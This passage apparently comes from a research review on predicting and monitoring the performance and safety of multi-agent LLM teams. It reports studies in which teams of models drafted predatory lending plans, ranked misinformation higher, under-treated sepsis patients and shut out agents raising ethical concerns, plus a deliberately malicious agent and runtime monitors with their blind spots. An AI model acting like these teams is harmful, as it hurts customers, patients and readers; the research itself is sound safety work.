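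Some later predictors are more explicitly about monitoring. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) estimates a team's chance of success mid-run from an agent's uncertainty, and *AgentForesight* (Zhang, 2026) is also designed to catch failures early. A forecast made before the first run can use only features of the design. *Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows* (Trirat, Jeong and Hwang, 2025) uses such features, including links, code and prompts. Its review of earlier work doesn't discuss AgentMonitor, so it provides no independent check of the 2024 results.

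### Rewriting messages to reduce harm

Because AgentMonitor intercepts every message, it can also change messages before they reach the next agent. Chan and colleagues used this to limit the damage from a malicious agent. They didn't try to predict harm from the agents' grades, so the experiment doesn't show whether the regression could predict safety.

AgentMonitor tested a team with a harmless agent, a helpful agent and a summariser, all running a version of Llama3-8B without its safety training. A second team added an agent instructed to give harmful and unhelpful answers. Both teams answered 100 prompts from each of three sets of dangerous or inappropriate requests (BeaverTails, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct). In some runs, either the same model or the ordinary, safety-trained Llama3-8B rewrote each agent's message to make it more harmless and helpful.

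An LLM judge compared the team's answer to each prompt with the answer of a single model working alone. The score is

(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws),

so it runs from −1, if the team loses every comparison, to 1, if it wins every one. The scores below compare the teams with a lone copy of the uncensored model. In each cell, harmlessness comes first and helpfulness second.

| Team | BeaverTails | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
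|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious agent | −0.08 / −0.29 | 0.94 / −0.08 | 0.16 / −0.26 |
| With malicious agent | −0.25 / −0.41 | −0.03 / −0.18 | −0.04 / −0.28 |
| With malicious agent and uncensored editor | −0.08 / −0.46 | 0.15 / −0.17 | 0.09 / −0.25 |
| With malicious agent and safety-trained editor | 0.47 / −0.42 | 0.92 / −0.20 | 0.70 / −0.50 |

The malicious agent lowered harmlessness by 0.97 on AdvBench but by 0.17 on BeaverTails and 0.20 on MaliciousInstruct. Its instructions were the same each time, so an operator who knew that one agent was malicious still could not have predicted the team's score by subtracting a fixed penalty.

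The paper's headline result is that AgentMonitor led to 6.2% less harmful content and 1.8% more helpful content on average. These numbers match the average change with the uncensored editor over nine comparisons between the team and a single model, with three different single models for each of the three prompt sets. They are changes of 0.062 and 0.018 in the score defined above, not in the share of harmful answers. The score can't give the team's harm rate because it records which of two answers is worse, not whether either is harmful. The judge's instructions also discourage draws, so a slight difference between two answers can count as a full win.

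Only the safety-trained editor produced large gains. It raised harmlessness on AdvBench from −0.03 to 0.92, almost back to the level of the team without a malicious agent. Across all nine comparisons, it raised harmlessness by an average of 0.61, about ten times as much as the uncensored editor did. But helpfulness fell in eight of the nine, and the average drop across all nine was 0.08.

Part of the gain comes from the editor also rewriting the summariser's final answer, so the user receives text from a safety-trained model instead of an uncensored one. The same safety-trained model, working alone, gave less harmful answers than the edited team on all three prompt sets. The edited team's harmlessness scores against it were −0.61 on BeaverTails, −0.06 on AdvBench and −0.29 on MaliciousInstruct.

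The paper's examples show how the two editors differed. When asked about using opioids without a prescription, the team produced advice that included buying them illegally. The uncensored editor changed "illegally" to "legally" and kept most of the rest. The safety-trained editor often replaced an agent's message with a refusal, and sometimes the uncensored summariser then refused too.

Chan and colleagues also varied which agents' messages the uncensored editor rewrote. Editing only the malicious agent's messages helped little, while editing only the summariser's answer sometimes worked better than editing every agent's messages. This comparison may be unreliable because one row of results for MaliciousInstruct has the same six values as a row for BeaverTails, probably due to a copying error.

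## Later predictors of team performance and failure

In AgentMonitor's data, teams with different links between agents also had different roles, so its regression could not separate the effects of links and roles. To isolate the effect of the agents' arrangement, Kim and colleagues kept the tasks, tools and computing budget the same and changed only the model and the way its copies worked together.

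Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked on six benchmarks, both alone and in independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams. The tasks were web research, financial analysis, crafting items in Minecraft, office work, repairing software and operating a computer from the command line. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks were run, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure (or lone agent). Success rates come from 50 to 100 tasks per combination on four benchmarks, but only 20 on the software and command-line ones. Each combination could use about the same number of tokens per task, so each agent in a team had fewer tokens than a lone agent.

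Whether a team helped depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, the average success rate was 34.9% for a lone agent and 63.1% for a centralised team. In Minecraft, it was 56.8% for a lone agent and 28.2% for a centralised team. Several agents can research different parts of a financial question at the same time, whereas crafting is a sequence of steps that depend on earlier ones. To make a stone wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory.

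### The regression equation

The equation starts from an average success rate of 0.430 and adds 19 terms, each a coefficient multiplied by a predictor. Ten of the terms are basic predictors and nine are interactions, which multiply two predictors together. The model's capability comes from the Intelligence Index, a composite of exams and coding tests, and enters twice, once squared. The other basic predictors are the success rate of a lone agent (the single-agent baseline), the number of tools, the number of agents and five measures of coordination:

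- Overhead is the number of extra turns a team takes, relative to a lone agent.
- Message density is the number of messages between agents per turn.
- Redundancy is how similar the agents' outputs are.
- Efficiency is the success rate divided by the relative number of turns.
- Error amplification estimates how much extra work results when mistakes spread between agents.

Kim and colleagues standardised the predictors, so a coefficient gives the change in the success rate when a predictor rises by one standard deviation.

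| Predictor | What it describes | Coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Agent | 0.126 (0.033 to 0.218) |
| Single-agent baseline | Agent and task | 0.250 (0.102 to 0.397) |
| Number of tools (log) | Task | 0.166 (0.095 to 0.236) |
| Number of agents (log) | Coordination | 0.040 (−0.074 to 0.155) |
| Five coordination measures | Coordination | Between −0.013 and 0.014; all intervals include zero |
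| Baseline × number of agents | Agent, task and coordination | −0.236 (−0.396 to −0.076) |
| Efficiency × tools | Coordination and task | −0.096 (−0.154 to −0.037) |
| Error amplification × baseline | Agent, task and coordination | −0.080 (−0.148 to −0.012) |
| Redundancy × number of agents | Coordination | 0.024 (0.002 to 0.047) |

The remaining six terms are the squared index and five interactions, and none of them differs clearly from zero.

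Readers can calculate only part of a prediction by hand, because the paper doesn't list the standard deviations. They can calculate the index's contribution, since its values for all nine models are public and have a standard deviation of about 9.2 points across the 260 combinations. GPT-5 scores 71 and GPT-5.2 scores 75, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 therefore raises the predicted success rate by 0.43 × 0.126 ≈ 0.054, or about 5 percentage points, not counting any change in the interaction terms. The inputs must be standardised first. An earlier version of the paper put a hybrid team's raw overhead and tool count into the equation and obtained a penalty of −1,159 for an outcome that runs from 0 to 1.

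Kim and colleagues gave every team with the same arrangement the same values for the coordination measures, whatever its model or task. For example, every centralised team has an overhead of 285%. Five arrangements provide only five sets of values, which is too few to separate the effects of team size and five coordination measures. Together, these predictors mostly identify a team's arrangement, so their individual coefficients shouldn't guide design.

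### How much the equation explains

To test the equation, Kim and colleagues split the 260 combinations into five parts, fitted it on four and predicted the fifth, repeating this until each part had been predicted. This gave the R² of 0.373. A much smaller equation, with only the Intelligence Index, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the baseline, the coordination measures and all the interactions together added very little accuracy.

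Prediction improved more when Kim and colleagues replaced the Intelligence Index with each model's average success rate working alone on the six benchmarks, which raised R² to 0.413. The two measures correlated at only 0.45, so general exams are a fairly poor guide to how well a model works as an agent. Part of the gain is circular, though, because the new measure is calculated from single-agent runs, which also make up a fifth of the outcomes that the equation predicts.

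Even this improved measure only describes ability at tasks, which is a weak stand-in for willingness to help other agents. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* found that ability didn't predict cooperation, even when agents were told to help and helping had no downside for them.

Anyone citing the work should check which version a figure comes from. Earlier versions covered 180 combinations on four benchmarks and reported an R² of 0.524 or 0.513. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, report 0.373. The new benchmarks also changed the equation itself:

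| Term | Coefficient with four benchmarks | Coefficient with six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, squared | 0.256 | −0.000 |
| Efficiency × tools | −0.330 | −0.096 |
| Overhead × tools | −0.141 | −0.033 |
| Error amplification × tools | −0.097 | 0.022 |

All four terms were statistically significant at first, but only efficiency × tools still is. The squared index had been the evidence that returns to capability accelerate. Adding two benchmarks removed that finding, so adding a seventh could plausibly change the equation again.

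The 260 combinations provide much less evidence about tasks than 260 independent results would, because they cover only six benchmarks. The number of tools, for instance, takes only six values, one per benchmark. When Kim and colleagues accounted for correlation between results on the same benchmark, only the single-agent baseline and its interaction with error amplification remained significant among the predictors they rechecked.

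### Choosing an arrangement

In an earlier version of their paper, Kim and colleagues reported that the equation picked the best arrangement 87% of the time, compared with 54% for a predictor that used only the model's capability. Both figures are for benchmarks that were also in the training data. A stronger baseline would be to pick whichever arrangement worked best for the other models on the same benchmark, which requires no equation. The 87% figure also stayed the same across versions while R² fell from 0.524 to 0.373, so it is hard to know how far to rely on it.

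The equation predicts less well for an unfamiliar task, such as the insurer's. Kim and colleagues report that it predicted absolute success rates poorly when they left out one whole benchmark at a time, but they don't give an R² for this test.

The test on newer models used a familiar benchmark, web research. The equation gave all three models the same predictions because they share an Intelligence Index of 75.

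| Arrangement | Predicted (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) | Gemini 3.0 Pro (%) | Gemini 3.0 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 52.1 | 45 | 36 | 34 |
| Independent | 41.3 | 35 | 40 | 36 |
| Centralised | 48.0 | 48 | 44 | 48 |
| Decentralised | 49.6 | 48 | 50 | 40 |
| Hybrid | 56.0 | 39 | 44 | 40 |

For GPT-5.2, the equation's five errors average 6.4 percentage points. (The often-quoted 7.1 comes from an earlier version.) Because the observed rates are close together, a forecast of 43% in every cell, the equation's own starting value, would have been off by only 4.8 points. Over all 15 cells, the constant forecast is off by 4.7 points on average and the equation by 7.7, and the equation's R² is about −2.8.

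Even small errors lower R² a lot here because the rates vary so little. With 100 tasks per cell, sampling error alone is about 5 points, roughly the spread of the whole table. Chance can explain why a centralised team beat a decentralised one for one model and lost for another, but it can't easily explain why the predicted rates for hybrid teams were 12 to 17 points too high for all three models. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the equation, which extends a straight line beyond the most capable model in the training data and underestimates the overhead penalty for strong models.

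The identical predictions also show that the equation didn't use the three models' lone-agent results, which ranged from 34% to 45%. Using them would have improved the forecasts for lone agents, but perhaps not for teams. The best team reached 48% with either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.0 Flash and 50% with Gemini 3.0 Pro, a range of 2 points compared with 11 for lone agents.

Teams that mix models are even harder to predict, and the equation covers only teams that run one model throughout. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised teams that paired a strong and a weak model from the same company did better with the strong model as worker than as coordinator. The difference was small, at 2 to 5 percentage points, but it went the same way for all three companies. With Anthropic's models, the team succeeded on 42% of tasks with the strong model as worker and 37% with it as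 coordinator. The worst result came from a team of two strong models, so averaging their capability scores would not have predicted it. Gemini 2.5 Pro coordinating GPT-5 workers succeeded on 17% of tasks, compared with 37% for a centralised team made up entirely of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also found a simpler result that may be more useful than the equation. Once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, adding agents is unlikely to improve performance. They now call this a practical selection rule, whereas an earlier version of their paper described the whole equation as universal. Under this rule, an insurer whose single agent already settles 80% of claims correctly would need a reason other than accuracy to build a team.

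The rule needs only one measurement of one agent. It was right in 15 of 16 cases (94%), covering eight models on both the software and command-line benchmarks. The published success rates give the same count if a team counts as helping whenever the best of the four team arrangements beats the lone agent.

This test is easy to pass for the cases below the threshold, because if all five arrangements were equally good, the best of four teams would beat the lone agent about four times in five by luck, leaving ties aside. All nine of these cases came out as predicted, but only six do if the average team replaces the best one. The seven cases at or above the threshold are more convincing, because in six of them all four teams did worse than the lone agent, which would rarely happen by luck. Some of this may still be chance, since an agent with a lucky score on 20 tasks will tend to look better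 than its teams.

The regression supports the rule less firmly than Kim and colleagues suggest. They cite the single-agent baseline, which stayed significant in the stricter analysis, but its positive coefficient shows only that success rates are higher where a lone agent does well. The rule depends on the negative interaction between the baseline and the number of agents, which was no longer significant in that analysis (p = 0.105). The baseline's interaction with error amplification stayed significant (p = 0.030) and also supports the rule, because every team arrangement amplifies errors more than a lone agent does.

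### Error amplification and safety

On Google's research blog, Kim and colleagues describe architecture as "a safety feature". Teams of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. They attribute the difference to the coordinator catching mistakes before they spread.

In the published averages, lone agents failed on 53% of tasks, centralised teams on 54% and independent teams on 63%, which is 1.18 times the rate for lone agents. The larger figures, including the factor of 17 for independent teams, are not ratios of failure rates. They come from an analysis of the tokens in the run records and estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. Both measures concern errors in doing the task, and a coordinator that catches a wrong figure in a financial report may be no better at noticing that the report contains somebody's medical history.

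### Ranking designs before they run

Kim and colleagues' equation can't distinguish two centralised teams that use the same model and tools but have different prompts. Trirat and colleagues built Agentic Predictor for choosing between designs that differ in such details. It takes a workflow, which is a team's design written as a program, and estimates how well the workflow will do on a described task.

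The predictor represents the workflow as a graph and reads its code and prompts. A neural network called an encoder combines the graph, code and prompts into a list of numbers. A second network learns from workflows with known results to predict performance from that list.

Results are expensive to collect because someone has to run each workflow. Trirat and colleagues therefore include an optional earlier training stage that uses designs from several fields without any results. The encoder compresses each design, and a decoder tries to rebuild the graph, code and prompts from the compressed form. The decoder can do this well only if the encoder keeps the details that distinguish one design from another. This stage is meant to reduce the number of completed runs the second network needs to learn which of those details matter.

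In use, the system generates many candidate workflows, ranks them by predicted performance and passes only the top few on for real testing. If the insurer applied this to its 81 possible teams and tested the best five with 300 runs each, it would need 1,500 runs instead of about 24,000. The ranking can be rough because the final choice is based on real runs, which correct any error in the predicted performance of the teams tested. However, a good design that ranks too low will never be tested.

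Ranking teams by task performance could discard the safest ones before anyone has measured their harm rates. A developer could in principle train the same networks to predict harm rates instead, but at a harm rate of around 1%, each training example would take hundreds of runs to measure.

### Monitoring a run in progress

Other systems monitor the team during a run for signs that it is going wrong, while an operator can still stop it.

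*ProMAS* (2026) aims to locate a mistake as it happens instead of auditing the conversation afterwards. It treats a run as a sequence of turns, each consisting of an agent and what that agent wrote. It represents the state of the conversation as a point in a space of meanings, and each turn moves the state to a new point. The model assumes that whether the next state is valid depends mainly on the current state and the latest move, as in a first-order Markov process.

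A simplified three-state example shows how such a process gives early warning. Suppose a sound conversation becomes doubtful on 5% of turns and otherwise stays sound. A doubtful conversation becomes sound again on 50% of turns, stays doubtful on 30% and becomes wrong on 20%. The chance of being wrong within two turns is then 1% from a sound state (0.05 × 0.20) and 26% from a doubtful one (0.20 + 0.30 × 0.20). A monitor that recognises the doubtful state can therefore raise an alarm before the conversation becomes wrong.

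The assumption holds only if the current state includes everything relevant from earlier turns. In the insurer's chain, the reading agent might misread a date at the start, and the error might do no damage until the paying agent uses the date several turns later. If the state no longer includes the date by then, the payment will look ordinary to the monitor.

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) uses anomaly detection, looking for behaviour that departs from a system's normal pattern. The framework monitors the whole team in real time and combines system-level features with the meaning of what the agents write. Anomaly detection doesn't require a list of every possible failure, so it suits teams whose failures are hard to foresee. However, it can flag unusual behaviour that is harmless, and it can miss harmful behaviour that is part of the system's normal pattern.

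False alarms limit both kinds of monitor, but they are a bigger problem for harm than for task failure because harm is rarer. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If a team fails on half of 10,000 tasks, the monitor raises 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 95% of alarms are real. If 1% of 10,000 claims end in harm, the same monitor raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15% are real. A monitor that seems precise on a benchmark with many failures could therefore raise more false alarms than staff can review when it is used on a system that rarely does harm.

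### What each system predicts

| System | Inputs | Target | Time of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentMonitor | Judge's grades, model capability, links between agents | Task accuracy | After all or part of the run |
| Equation of Kim and colleagues | Model capability, single-agent baseline, tools, arrangement | Task success rate | Before the run, with coordination values from earlier runs |
| Agentic Predictor | Task description, workflow graph, code and prompts | Workflow performance | Before the run |
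| *ProMAS* | Messages so far | Reasoning mistakes | During the run |
| LumiMAS | System-level features and the meaning of messages | Anomalies | During the run |

AgentMonitor's held-out rank correlation of 0.89 is not directly comparable with the other regression's held-out R² of 0.373, which implies an ordinary correlation of at least about 0.61. AgentMonitor's predictions used data from the runs themselves, and its correlation fell to about 0.58 on unfamiliar arrangements or tasks.

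None of the five systems predicts how often a team does harm in ordinary use. Four of them predict task results or mistakes in reasoning, and a team can reason correctly towards a harmful action. LumiMAS comes closest because it detects anomalies, and a harmful run may also be unusual. But if the insurer's writing agent quotes a diagnosis in every letter to a repair shop, the disclosure is normal for that team, and a detector trained on those runs would be unlikely to flag it.

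## The same model tested alone and in a team

Several research groups have tested how working in a team changes a model's safety by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents that all run the same model. The difference between the two safety scores is the single-versus-team gap, and a negative gap means the team was less safe.

A forecaster can apply a fixed correction to solo scores only if the gap between solo and team scores is stable across models and tasks, so the gap's variation matters as much as its size.

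### Tasks with a business goal and an ethical one

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. The eight researchers, five of whom work at Anthropic, mainly tested Anthropic's Claude models.

Ten of the tasks ask for a consulting proposal, and each is based on conduct that a US federal agency has penalised. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%, and its data show that it often earns most from poorer and minority customers who extend their loans or pay late fees. The team's managers, specialists and interns email one another, and a communications director writes the proposal. The single agent gets a list of the same roles and simulates the discussion itself, so role-playing is less likely to explain the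 results.

The other two tasks involve writing software. A project manager divides the work among coding agents, which approve one another's code. One program recommends 50 news articles from a collection in which misinformation attracts more views on average. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

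To grade the proposals, Shen and colleagues averaged the scores of seven LLM judges on two rubrics. Proposals score higher on the business rubric for qualities such as originality, cost savings and speed. The eight headings of the ethics rubric, including discrimination, cruelty and personal freedoms, come from the constitution that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The researchers scored the software without judges, by running it on new data and counting the views and misinformation, or the costs and missed sepsis cases. They put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. An ethics score measures how bad a proposal or program is, so it isn't a team harm rate.

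The earlier result that teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics comes from tests of Claude Opus 4.1. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes the bank's case, which shows one of the starkest differences. The lone agent refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed financial-health programmes instead, scoring 1.0 on ethics and 0.1 on business. The team planned to find customers through low-income zip codes and offer them automatic refinancing, and it added paperwork to satisfy regulators. It scored 0.35 on ethics and 0.8 on business.

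Refusals explain only part of the difference. They receive top marks for ethics, and lone agents refused more often. In the team, agents willing to continue stopped emailing those that refused, so one agent's refusal didn't stop the proposal. Over the ten consulting tasks, the gap was 2.92 points on the judges' original scale of 1 to 7. Excluding refusals, it was 2.27 points, or 78% of the full gap. The teams' proposals were therefore worse even when both sides complied, but an operator should care about the larger gap, because a refusal also prevents harm.

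Human raters, like the judges, scored lone agents' proposals higher than teams' proposals. Shen and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 74 proposals on four levels without telling them whether a lone agent or a team had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human ratings averaged 0.72 for lone agents and 0.38 for teams, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the judges. The rank correlation between human and judge ratings was 0.566, so the judges are only a rough guide to any single proposal. Part of the disagreement may come from the human ratings, since only one person rated each proposal.

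### Whether a newer model closes the gap

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. They then fitted a regression with an interaction term:

score = a + β₁ × team + β₂ × newer + β₃ × team × newer.

"Team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a lone agent, and "newer" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The starting value a is a lone Opus 4.1 agent's score, and it can differ between consulting tasks. β₁ is the gap for Opus 4.1, and β₂ is how much the lone agent improves with the newer model. The interaction effect β₃ is the extra improvement that only the team gets, so the gap for Opus 4.5 is β₁ + β₃.

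| Ethics score | Gap, Opus 4.1 (β₁) | Lone agent's improvement (β₂) | Team's extra improvement (β₃) | Gap, Opus 4.5 (β₁ + β₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | 0.066 | 0.438 | −0.045 |
| News | −0.142 | 0.213 | 0.000 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | 0.024 | 0.147 | −0.007 |

The gap nearly closed in consulting and sepsis but didn't change in news, where the team and the lone agent both improved by 0.213. In consulting, the team improved by 0.504, more than seven times as much as the lone agent. The lone agent had little room to improve there, since Opus 4.1 already averaged 5.75 out of 7 when it complied and 6.86 when it refused. The ratio in sepsis was similar. An analyst who had seen only the solo scores would have expected the team to improve by as much as the lone agent, which would have been right for news but far too low for consulting and sepsis.

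The teams' business advantage also shrank, from 0.550 to 0.062 in consulting and from 0.163 to 0.013 in sepsis. Opus 4.5 teams were therefore almost as ethical as a lone agent on these tasks, but hardly more effective.

Sonnet 4, another Claude model, had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's, but Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models. The lack of a consistent gap doesn't mean the OpenAI teams were safe. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, so there was less room for a gap. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, which made their teams less effective than a lone agent. Grading with a rubric based on OpenAI's published specification gave similar results, with differences in only some scenarios, including the bank's.

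### Ninety versions of the consultancy

Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies that differed in size (from 3 to 16 agents), reporting structure, roles and email contacts. Some agents had ordinary, benign prompts, while others were prompted to ignore ethics. In a regression across the teams, a larger share of benign agents was associated with higher ethics scores and lower business scores. Structure mattered little, although hierarchies and teams built around a central hub scored slightly lower on both measures.

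The consultancies with the best trade-offs between ethics and business scores had agents that were either all benign or all told to ignore ethics. No other team matched any of these consultancies on one score while beating it on the other. Adding even a few agents told to ignore ethics to a benign team lowered its ethics score without a proportionate gain in its business score.

This result gives only limited support to forecasts from individual agents. In the regression, the share of agents with harmful instructions predicted the team's ethics better than the team's structure did, but that share ranged from none to all. An insurer choosing among well-behaved models has a much narrower range, so differences between its agents would explain less. The structures were also all variants of one consultancy working by email. They don't cover changes such as the order of review, which affected loan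 approvals in the study by Bajaj and colleagues.

On the two software tasks, teams of two, four and eight Opus 4.1 agents all scored lower on ethics than a single agent. Most of the drop came between one agent and two. With Opus 4.5, by contrast, ethics scores fell as the team grew.

### Five Claude models

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, repeated the two software tasks with five Claude models, including Mythos Preview, the most capable of them. All four researchers had also worked on the earlier study, so this isn't an independent replication. In their standard team, a manager split the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. The coders had no contact with one another. They ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times.

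In the sepsis task, treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. No program can meet both targets, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis and the budget covers at most 14 treatments. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the program catches. In the news task, the score is the share of recommended articles that aren't misinformation.

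| Model | Sepsis gap (points) | News gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |

Mythos Preview has the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Across the five models, the rank correlation between the two gaps is −0.3. This gives an operator no reason to expect that a model with a small gap on one task will have a small gap on another, though with so few models it is not evidence of a real negative relationship.

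Srinivasan and colleagues give the gaps as numbers but show absolute scores only in charts, so an exact rank correlation between solo and team scores isn't available. It would be weak evidence anyway with only five models, because a random ordering has a 1 in 24 chance of producing a correlation of 0.9 or higher.

Two safety measures, described below, raised the Mythos Preview team's average on sepsis by 84 points. No average can exceed 100%, so the standard team caught at most 16% of sepsis cases and the lone agent at most 75%. A team that deliberately put cost first could have caught up to half the cases within the budget. The low score may therefore be due more to programs that nobody had properly checked than to a decision to save money.

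Opus 4.1's gap on news was almost the same in the two studies, at −14 and −15 points, but its gap on sepsis was −15 points in the first study and −5 in the second. Changes in method could explain the difference on sepsis. The team in the second study had a fixed size, ran on new software and dropped the step in which coders approved one another's work, and the two studies scaled their scores differently. The difference could also be due to chance, since a gap on sepsis has a standard error of about 5 to 7 points. With an error that large, the gaps of −5 and −1 can't be distinguished from zero.

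The larger gaps are well beyond chance. The −35 points for Opus 4.6 would have surprised anyone who had concluded from the first study that newer models close the sepsis gap, although the new team design may partly explain this result.

Srinivasan and colleagues also repeated the ten consulting tasks. They confirmed the gap for Opus 4.1 and found some gaps for Opus 4.7 and smaller ones for the other models. They excluded runs that produced no proposal, including 124 of 150 runs of a lone Sonnet 4.6 agent prompted to put business first. If many of those runs were refusals, excluding them removes the lone agent's safest behaviour and understates the gap. Shen and colleagues gave refusals the highest score, so the two studies didn't measure quite the same gap.

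### Diffusion of responsibility

Both studies suggest that each agent in a team leaves safety to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, as when each bystander in an emergency expects someone else to help.

In the transcript of one news run, Shen and colleagues found that one agent had written documentation promising to minimise misinformation, while another had written code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be misinformation. Misinformation made up 88% of the top 50 articles, compared with 20% for the lone agent's program. This could be a simple coding error, but an agent responsible for the whole program might have noticed it. In the consulting tasks, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, and later left those colleagues out of the conversation.

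Srinivasan and colleagues measured this behaviour by having an LLM judge read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had found harmful results, and whether any had then tried to fix them. With Mythos Preview on the sepsis task, the standard team did each of these less often than the lone agent.

A mediation analysis estimates how much of the gap these behaviours account for. The researchers first ran a regression that included only the model and the arrangement. Averaged over the five models, the lone agent scored 0.241 higher than the standard team on sepsis. They then added the three behaviours one at a time, so that the regression compared runs in which agents had behaved alike:

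| The regression also accounts for | Lone agent's remaining advantage, sepsis | Lone agent's remaining advantage, news |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.241 | 0.124 |
| Testing | 0.184 | 0.113 |
| Testing and discovering | 0.168 | 0.113 |
| Testing, discovering and fixing | 0.039 | 0.104 |

On sepsis, the advantage falls from 0.241 to 0.039, a drop of 84%. Scores depended most on whether agents tried to fix the harm they found. With the model and arrangement held constant, runs in which an agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it scored 0.28 higher than runs without testing. Runs in which agents found harm but didn't try to fix it scored 0.08 lower than runs without testing, probably because agents find more harm in worse programs.

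On the news task, the same three behaviours explain only 16% of the gap, and the result isn't statistically significant. Agents rarely discovered misinformation in the first place. In the standard team, they did so in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% for harm on the sepsis task.

The 84% doesn't prove causation. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random but couldn't assign the behaviours, so some other factor might lead to both more testing and a better score. The judge also had each run's final score before reading the transcripts. It had to quote evidence for everything it recorded, but the score may still have influenced its judgements.

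In the same regressions, which of the five models was used explains 5% of the variance in safety scores across runs on sepsis and 24% on news. No solo score could explain more. Adding the arrangement, including whether the model worked alone, raises these figures to 21% and 30%, so on sepsis the arrangement adds about three times as much as the model explains. All of these percentages would probably be higher for scores averaged over many runs.

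### Restoring the lone agent's behaviour

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the standard team. The most reliable one combined a safety lead with a safety document. The safety lead is a coder who is responsible for the safety of the whole program and is allowed to change any file. The safety document sets out what the finished system must achieve, and the manager writes it before dividing up the work.

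| Arrangement | Gain over standard team, sepsis (points) | Gain over standard team, news (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Lone agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

On sepsis, the combination brought all five models back to the lone agent's range, and the worst runs improved too. On news, it brought every model except Opus 4.6 within a few points of the lone agent; Opus 4.6 stayed 8 points below. A similar pair of measures also worked best in consulting with Opus 4.1, where an ethics lead by itself beat the lone agent's score.

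Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers' prompts told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. Neither did telling every coder that they were responsible for safety. The insurer's equivalent of the successful change would be an agent that can stop any payment or letter, and a written list of what the whole team must prevent.

### Moral opinions in a group

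*MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) measured opinions instead of actions. It asked six smaller models to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with 90 moral statements, some about accepting harm for a greater good and others about making sacrifices for strangers. Each model answered alone and then in a group of six copies that discussed each statement for four rounds. Lone agents got the same prompt as group members, including the claim that they belonged to a group, so the prompt can't explain the difference between their answers.

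For most models, the group's answers differed from the solo agent's, often by moving towards the ends of the scale. Erisken and colleagues conclude that solo answers don't generally predict group answers, but their statistical test shows only that the two differ. If every group had moved one point towards the nearer end of the scale, all the answers would have changed, but an analyst could still have predicted them exactly from the solo answers.

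The models also differed in why they changed their answers. An LLM judge attributed convergence to peer pressure in 62.8% of the relevant responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and 42.7% from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.2% from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. In mixed groups with a supervisor, the share was 28.5% if the supervisor was benign and 43.9% if it was instructed to push agents away from their first answers. Testing an agent alone can't measure how easily it gives in to peer pressure, because no other agent disagrees with it.

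Solo answers were also unstable. Erisken and colleagues reversed both the statements and the answer scale, which should have left the scores unchanged. Yet most models' scores on accepting harm shifted a lot, sometimes to the other side of neutral. A measure this sensitive to wording would predict a group's behavior poorly even if groups behaved exactly like their members.

### Hazards in ordinary computer work

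Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, studied agents that operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Their benchmark, OS-BLIND, has 300 tasks, each with harmless instructions and a hidden danger. A user might ask an agent to follow the instructions in an email that turns out to contain malware, or to forward a document that includes passwords. A task counts as harmful if the agent causes the harm in at least one of three runs.

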